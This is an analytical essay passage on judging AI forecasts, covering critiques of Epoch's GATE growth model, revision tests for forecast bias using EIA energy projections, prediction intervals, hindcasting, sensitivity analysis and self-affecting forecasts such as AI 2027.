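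In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin said they thought the growth GATE predicts was far too fast. They put the probability of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimate. Such growth would require the world's average worker, counting people who clean houses or dig for ore by hand, to produce over a fifth more within a year. Benzell tried the most pessimistic settings that Epoch's online version allowed, and world output in the model still grew by 10% in 2030.

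Benzell's strongest objection is that GATE has one representative household decide how much the world saves, which determines how much money is available for AI. But full automation would move all income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers. Governments can also change national saving by running deficits. Benzell had advised Epoch to let users set the saving rate.

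He also doubted that anyone could estimate the elasticity of substitution between trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He argued that most pairs of tasks may be easy to substitute, but the few that are not will hold back the economy. He therefore recommended that users choose settings with strong bottlenecks.

Potlogea and Ho agree that 23% growth in 2027 is "extremely unlikely". They don't name the podcast, but they answer similar objections. Among other replies, they say that critics attack GATE from both directions, and that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until the results look normal may be forcing the model to give the desired answer. They conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain.

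The second reply is a fair warning. The first is weaker, because Greenblatt disputes how fast AI improves in the model, while Benzell and Fradkin mostly dispute how fast the economy responds. Both criticisms could be right, and the errors would not cancel in that case, because AI would advance sooner than in GATE but its effect on output would still arrive later.

### Slow adoption in a model with feedback

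In GATE, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is capable and the planner considers the compute worth the cost. No company has to choose a supplier, retrain its staff or get permission from a regulator. The model also treats AI software as a perfect substitute for a person, so physical tasks don't need robots.

In the equations above, annual growth depends heavily on how quickly firms adopt AI. Suppose the automated share rises from 10 to 30%, AI labour is unlimited in those tasks, and workers switch tasks freely. Output then rises by about 51%. If firms adopt the AI over two years, output grows by 23% a year, which is coincidentally the same as the default result. If they take ten years to adopt the same AI, it grows by 4.2% a year.

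Ten years would not be unusually slow, judging by how long computers and the internet took to spread in Arnon's data. Fradkin compares the necessary robots to electric cars, which still make up only part of the world's car fleet. He also cites the productivity J-curve, an idea from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a major technology first spend years reorganising, and the statistics don't count the new organisation as output. Measured growth can therefore look weak while firms are preparing for a large gain.

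Slow adoption also weakens the feedback from output to investment, though less than one might expect, because early investment in GATE doesn't come from growth that AI has already caused. The planner foresees the later gains and takes the investment from ordinary capital and consumption. Slow adoption would make those gains worth less, by about a fifth for a five-year delay at GATE's discount rate of 5% a year. Real investors would probably cut their spending by more, because they can't be sure the gains will ever arrive.

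A model needs a separate parameter for this type of friction. Arnon's calculation has one, an adoption rate, but lacks the feedback from output to AI that GATE includes. GATE has no adoption rate, and its labour add-on is a poor substitute because it slows the movement of workers out of automated tasks but still lets AI enter those tasks immediately.

### What GATE shares with the energy models

GATE avoids two causes of the low solar projections in climate-economy models. Its costs fall in response to research spending rather than on a fixed schedule, and it doesn't impose a low cap on how fast compute can grow or how much of the economy AI can automate.

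GATE's adjustment costs resemble the penalties on fast-growing industries that Henze found in some climate-economy models. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If the world's total stock of AI compute grew that fast, the new chips would cost 100 times the normal price in GATE. The model's planner pays such prices because automation is so valuable to it. Part of the $25 trillion therefore probably goes to the extra cost of expanding quickly.

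GATE also has something close to a floor cost, because it caps the efficiency of algorithms at 10,000 times its 2025 level. By the time algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, the cap halves the growth that a given research effort would otherwise produce. If efficiency grew 3× a year, algorithms would reach that point in about four years. At the 6× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, they would reach it in under three.

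Epoch describes the limit as highly speculative. It estimated the possible improvement in three ways. A calculation for image recognition suggested ten orders of magnitude, and a comparison with the human brain suggested twelve. Assuming that past progress would continue for about as long as it already had gave four, which Epoch chose as the default.

In GATE, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with research spending, but it starts low and responds weakly. It begins at 70% a year, and ten times as much spending raises it by a factor of only 1.4. At the starting rate, algorithms double in efficiency about every sixteen months, whereas Epoch's own study of language models had found a doubling every eight months. Epoch chose the slower rate because it reasoned that progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on particular benchmarks. Cotra made almost the same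 adjustment in Bio Anchors, where it delayed the forecast by about eight years.

The compute requirement also comes from Bio Anchors, and may be out of date for much the same reason that old solar prices were. Cotra measured it using 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts effective compute from 2025, and Epoch doesn't mention a conversion when explaining the number. Five years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year would make the requirement about 240 times smaller.

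GATE's published settings are inconsistent on the returns to research, which Epoch considers among the model's most important parameters. In the documentation, each doubling of spending on algorithms eventually produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, but the values in the *GATE* paper imply only 0.44.

GATE also holds TFP constant, which makes long-run growth too low. In the model, neither AI nor people ever invent a better battery or a cheaper way to run a factory. The paper says this may make its estimates of AI's economic effect too conservative. It also says the all-knowing planner could create a "substantial upward bias", because real companies would invest less in research.

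These errors partly offset one another. Updating only the technical inputs, with faster algorithms and a lower compute requirement, would bring GATE's surge in growth even closer to the present. The growth forecast would probably be worse despite the more accurate inputs, because the assumptions of fast adoption and perfect foresight would remain.

### When an exploratory model becomes a forecast

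Epoch's documentation describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not as what Epoch expects. The default run calculates how much the world should invest if AI will eventually do every task and everybody knows it. The $25 trillion result is reasonable under those assumptions, even though the world didn't invest that much. Scoring it as a forecast of 2025 would mostly test whether the world behaves like a perfectly informed planner, which nobody believes.

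It would be fairer to enter actual investment into GATE and compare the resulting automation and growth with the data. This is equivalent to rerunning an old IEA scenario with the policies governments actually adopted. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists calibrating GATE with real-world data as further work, to help it produce realistic predictions.

Fradkin thinks GATE is valuable mainly because it lets economists and technologists argue about the same equations. An absurd growth rate can be useful for that purpose, because it makes people look for the assumption that caused it.

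But anyone who uses a GATE result as evidence about the real world is treating the model as a forecast, regardless of how it is documented. A government would be doing this if it planned its budget around the 23%. Potlogea and Ho do it more mildly when they take the $25 trillion as some evidence that current investment is too low. The gap between the model and reality might mean that investors are making a mistake or that the model is wrong. GATE can't be used to tell which, since it assumes that its planner is right.

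GATE's developers find it hard to understand economists who confidently reject explosive growth, because their simulations produce a large acceleration "more often than not". But that frequency isn't informative, because the model's settings don't cover what the sceptics believe. Users can limit automation to, say, 80% of tasks, but no setting makes firms take decades to adopt AI that already works.

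## How can bias be detected before the outcome is known?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will surpass human researchers in 2027. But many forecasters publish regular updates, and the changes between them can reveal bias years before the outcome is known.

### The revision test

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) proposed testing repeated forecasts of the same thing, such as solar capacity in 2030, by checking whether past revisions predict the next one. They can't if each forecast uses all the information available, because then only new information can change the forecast.

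Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, set out the algebra. Let F be the forecast at time t, y the outcome, and R each later revision up to the final date T, when the forecast equals the outcome:

y − Fₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T

The amount by which today's forecast is too low equals the sum of future revisions. If past revisions help to predict future ones, they also help to predict the error. Revisions to an efficient forecast follow no predictable pattern, so a steady series of upward revisions suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to news.

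Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 200, but a cautious forecaster starts at 100 and closes half the gap each year, going to 150 and then 175. An outsider who notices the pattern can add the last revision, 25, to 175 and get 200 immediately.

Caution in revising forecasts is common. In 50 of Nordhaus's 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, successive revisions were positively correlated.

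A forecaster can pass a test for correlated revisions and still be biased, since someone who is always too low and never changes the forecast has no revisions to correlate. Bakhshi and colleagues found a milder case in a survey of about 70 fund managers, who forecast British inflation for seven dates, typically 23 times for each date. For six of the seven dates, most of the managers' average forecasts were too high, but the revisions gave no significant evidence of inefficiency. The 23 forecasts for one date also amount to little more than one independent observation, since a single shock can affect them all.

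### How many revisions are enough?

The IEA raised the starting point of its solar projections every year and kept annual additions nearly flat, so its figure for a fixed year such as 2030 must have risen in most editions. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely and independent, the chance of ten upward revisions in a row is one in 1,024, and the chance of ten in the same direction is one in 512.

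The AI Futures Project's four recent revisions moved its dates earlier three times and later once. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, four revisions would split at least that unevenly 10 times out of 16, and all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. At least six revisions in the same direction are needed to get below the usual 5% standard, since six would happen by chance one time in 32. With quarterly updates, that would take a year and a half.

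The order of the revisions adds little evidence of slow adjustment. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before the group published *AI 2027*. With that shift included, although it concerns a different milestone, the forecasts moved later twice and then earlier three times. Five coin tosses would also switch sides no more than once 31% of the time.

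The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government agency separate from the IEA, provides a real example. It publishes an *Annual Energy Outlook* and compares old editions with what happened. An error table from the EIA shows how far successive editions were from actual gas-fired electricity generation in 2021:

| Edition | Error for 2021 |
|---|---|
| 2015 | −29% |
| 2016 | −26% |
| 2017 | −24% |
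| 2018 | −12% |
| 2019 | −1% |
| 2020 | +4% |
| 2021 | −9% |
| 2022 | −1% |

By 2019 the EIA had raised this projection four times in a row. An outsider who expected the run to continue would have been right about the next revision, but raising the 2019 projection in anticipation would have made it worse, because it was already almost exactly right. A count that begins in 2015 also makes the run look more impressive than the full record does, because the 2015 edition had cut the previous year's projection.

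### Why an honest forecast can drift

Nordhaus's result holds exactly for expected values (probability-weighted averages). It doesn't hold for medians, which most AI forecasters publish. It also doesn't imply that upward and downward revisions are equally likely. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains that many small revisions in one direction can balance a few large ones in the other.

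Suppose a kind of AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment, at a rate of 10% a year. There is then about a 90% chance that it does not arrive in the next twelve months. The table gives the forecast number of years from today:

| | Forecast now | A year later, if AI has not arrived | A year later, if it has | Average of the later forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
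| Median | 6.9 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 7.2 |

The mean stays at 10.0 on average, as it must in theory, while the median drifts later. Both forecasts will probably move later by a year, and anyone can predict this. The chance of ten such delays in a row is 37%, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could push back the predicted date of AI every year for a decade.

Yudkowsky had mocked people for updating in predictable directions. Lewis, writing partly in reply, argues that a better check for underconfidence is whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, though this requires a long record across many questions.

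Skew does not explain why the IEA's solar capacity forecasts kept rising. Capacity can't fall below zero but can end up many times higher than expected, so the long tail is on the high side. A forecast of the expected value should therefore usually fall slightly and occasionally rise sharply as new data arrives.

Policy assumptions can also cause drift. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that its projections let tax credits for wind and solar expire on schedule, but Congress extended them several times. Each extension led to a predictable upward revision, even if the model was sound. A failed revision test therefore shows that the published number was a poor expected value, but not which part of the model or its assumptions caused the error.

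### The EIA's reviews of its own forecasts

The US Energy Information Administration has long compared its projections with the results, and its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* covers editions back to 1982. In the latest review, projections were too high for total energy use and coal, and too low for oil, natural gas, wind and solar. Projections of electricity prices and nuclear generation were fairly close.

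Outsiders can adjust for some errors because the cause is known. New laws have usually made the economy more energy-efficient, so a projection that assumes no new laws will usually overestimate energy use per dollar of economic output. Other errors came from technology. Shale gas drilling became so productive that in some years gas production exceeded even the scenario designed to represent plentiful oil and gas.

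The EIA's new data file covers most of its scenarios since 2005, so outsiders can choose their own tests. The nearest equivalent for AI is the grading of *AI 2027*, which covers only one edition.

### Ranges built from past errors

A record like the EIA's can also show how uncertain the next forecast is. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, did this for 18 quantities in the *Annual Energy Outlook*. The basic method is simple:

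1. Collect the errors of past forecasts made, for example, five years ahead.
2. Measure how widely they are spread.
3. Put a range of that width around the new five-year forecast.

If past log errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a forecast of 1,000 would have a 95% range of about 510 to 1,970.

Kaack and colleagues built ranges from the EIA's forecast errors up to 2002 and tested them on forecasts published from 2003 to 2014. A normal distribution centred on the EIA's forecast was the best method for 9 of the 18 quantities and the best or second best for 14. The ranges between the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values, so people who treat a set of scenarios as a range of likely outcomes will be far too confident.

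Shifting the forecast to remove its past bias made it less accurate for most of the 18 quantities, because the bias had changed. The exceptions were coal production and household energy use. But the 18 quantities do not include solar or wind, where the errors were much more persistent.

The method that did best could fail badly for solar because it uses the standard deviation of past errors, which measures their spread around the average error. If every past forecast were exactly one doubling too low, the standard deviation would be zero and the new range would have no width. Measuring the errors from zero instead would give a sensible width.

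The larger problem for AI is the lack of past forecast errors. Kaack and colleagues considered about 30 yearly data points very few, and no current model of AI progress or economic impact has even one completed ten-year forecast. A forecaster can instead base the width of the forecast range on how much the quantity has varied, as Farmer and Lafond's error formula does for costs. The range should also narrow as the forecast date approaches if that date is fixed. Krüger and Plett (2022) developed statistical methods for such forecasts.

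### What a hindcast of an AI model would need

A hindcast avoids the wait by giving an old model only old data. For an AI model, a fair one has four requirements:

1. Archived vintages. The test must use the forecast and parameter values that the modellers published at the time, including ones they later regretted.
2. Frozen code. If the modellers have since repaired the program, the test measures the repair as well. GATE's documentation and paper disagree on the returns to research, so a tester would have to know which version ran.
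3. Data as people knew them at the time. Later corrections can improve an old forecast unfairly.
4. Outcomes fixed in advance. The tester must decide what counts as an automated coder, for example, before seeing which definition suits the model.

Revisions to past measurements can change a forecast more than one might expect. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a test suite with 31 very long tasks instead of 14. In March, it reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. Suppose the measured horizon had quadrupled in a year, doubling every six months. If the fix lowers only the latest figure by 20%, the growth is 3.2-fold and the doubling time is 7.2 months. A forecast that requires ten more doublings would then move back by nearly a year.

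METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both versions of the data and the analysis code available, so a hindcast could use the older data. In economics, Croushore (2025) notes that most tests of whether growth forecasts respond properly to monetary policy have used final, revised data.

Knowledge of the outcome can also influence a hindcast by a person or an AI. *Hindcast* (2026) gives the example of a language model that picks Argentina to win the 2022 World Cup with near-certainty because its training data include reports of the result. The paper's test lets the model search only Reddit posts from before a chosen date and compares its forecast with a prediction market's on that date. It also runs the model without those posts to measure how much it has memorized.

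Small hindcasts of AI benchmarks exist. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) divided AI models into four groups by date, fitted a trend to the first group to predict the second, then fitted the first two to predict the third, and so on. The best method used release date to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict a benchmark score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Release date was a better predictor than training computation. But this error measure ignores whether predictions were too high or too low, so it can't reveal bias, and the test included few leading models.

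### Replacing one number with a range

The simplified Bio Anchors calculation used a single guess for algorithmic progress, and a hindcast can replace it with a range. In Cotra's main source, the computation needed halved every 16 months. Suppose she had treated this as the median and given a 90% chance to halving times within a factor of two of it, from 8 to 32 months, using a lognormal distribution. With every other input unchanged, the dates are:

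| Chance that AI arrives by then | Halving time | Yearly algorithmic progress | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 months | 2.4x | 2035 |
| 25% | 12 months | 2.0x | 2037 |
| 50% | 16 months | 1.7x | 2040 |
| 75% | 21 months | 1.5x | 2043 |
| 90% | 27 months | 1.4x | 2046 |

Uncertainty in one input spreads the middle 80% of dates over 11 years. Cotra's own rate is near the slow end of the range, so her adjustment for caution would have been noticeable.

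The median date is still only the date for the median rate, though, and the later estimate of 3x a year would have had only about a 4% chance. A narrower distribution, based only on the halving times of 13 to 36 months that Cotra's sources reported, would have excluded it. The data available in 2020 did not determine how wide the range should be.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the result. The simplest version changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses, so the measured effect can depend on those guesses. In one calculation, raising the compute requirement a hundredfold delays AI by about eight years if algorithms improve by 1.3x a year, but by less than three years if they improve by 3x a year.

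A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. One common measure for an input X and a predicted date Y is

share of variance due to X = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

To calculate input X's share of the variance in the predicted date, the modeller fixes X at one value, averages the date over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of X. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the date. If the shares of all the independent inputs add up to much less than 1, the inputs interact strongly.

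METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) varies each of eight parameters in turn, draws the others from probability distributions, and reports the median date. The date is most sensitive to how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how fast automation spreads as AI improves. In the more complex AI Futures Model, according to METR (2026), changing a single parameter can move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. That parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and there is little data to estimate it from.

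Sensitivity analysis of one model can't show that several models share a mistake. Many timeline models use METR's time horizons, so they would share any error in those estimates. The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit rival growth curves about equally well. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, though correcting them would move the dates by only about a year, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months per doubling.

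When models share a dataset, analysts should change the shared numbers in all of them at once. If every forecast date then moves by three years, the models agreed largely because they used the same data. Analysts should run this check on the November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. Several of their simple extrapolations fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but two of these used employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and a third used Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. Analysts should be equally cautious about agreement between forecasters, since Mowshowitz describes many people revising their timelines in response to the same METR report.

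### Correcting too much

A forecaster who has just been too low may respond by aiming too high. A standard statistical remedy is to correct for only part of the average past error:

share to correct = n ÷ (n + s²/b²)

Here n is the number of independent past errors, s is their scatter, and b is the size of bias that seemed typical before they were known. If s and b are equal, the justified correction is half the error when there is one past error, and 80% of the average error when there are four.

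Correcting a whole forecast for its early error can make some of its predictions worse, as *AI 2027* shows. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, as it had in 2025, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But by November 2026, AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted, so applying the full correction to that prediction would have increased its error.

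### Judging a model by one famous miss

A single bad forecast is weak evidence about a model that makes hundreds. The EIA's solar projections were too low but its coal projections were too high, so someone who knew only the solar projections would wrongly expect all its forecasts to be too low.

Many forecasters can also make the same error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. All these forecasts cover the same 18 months, so one unexpected acceleration could explain most of the errors.

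A famous success can mislead too. Lewis imagines ten events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives a 90% chance, while one forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on each of those the forecaster looks better than the crowd. But the forecaster's overall Brier score is higher, and so worse, at 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180, because the score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

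Some forecasts affect what they predict. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies agree to slow down, the AI researcher will arrive later than forecast even if the model was right. The forecast could also speed up its arrival by persuading investors to put more money into AI.

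The outcome is a poor test of a conditional forecast if the condition was not met, as with an IEA scenario that assumed policies governments never adopted. Modellers can state the condition precisely enough for others to judge whether it held, and publish predictions for the months before any slowdown could take effect. After a pause in AI development, an auditor could still rerun the frozen model with the computation and research staff that companies actually used.
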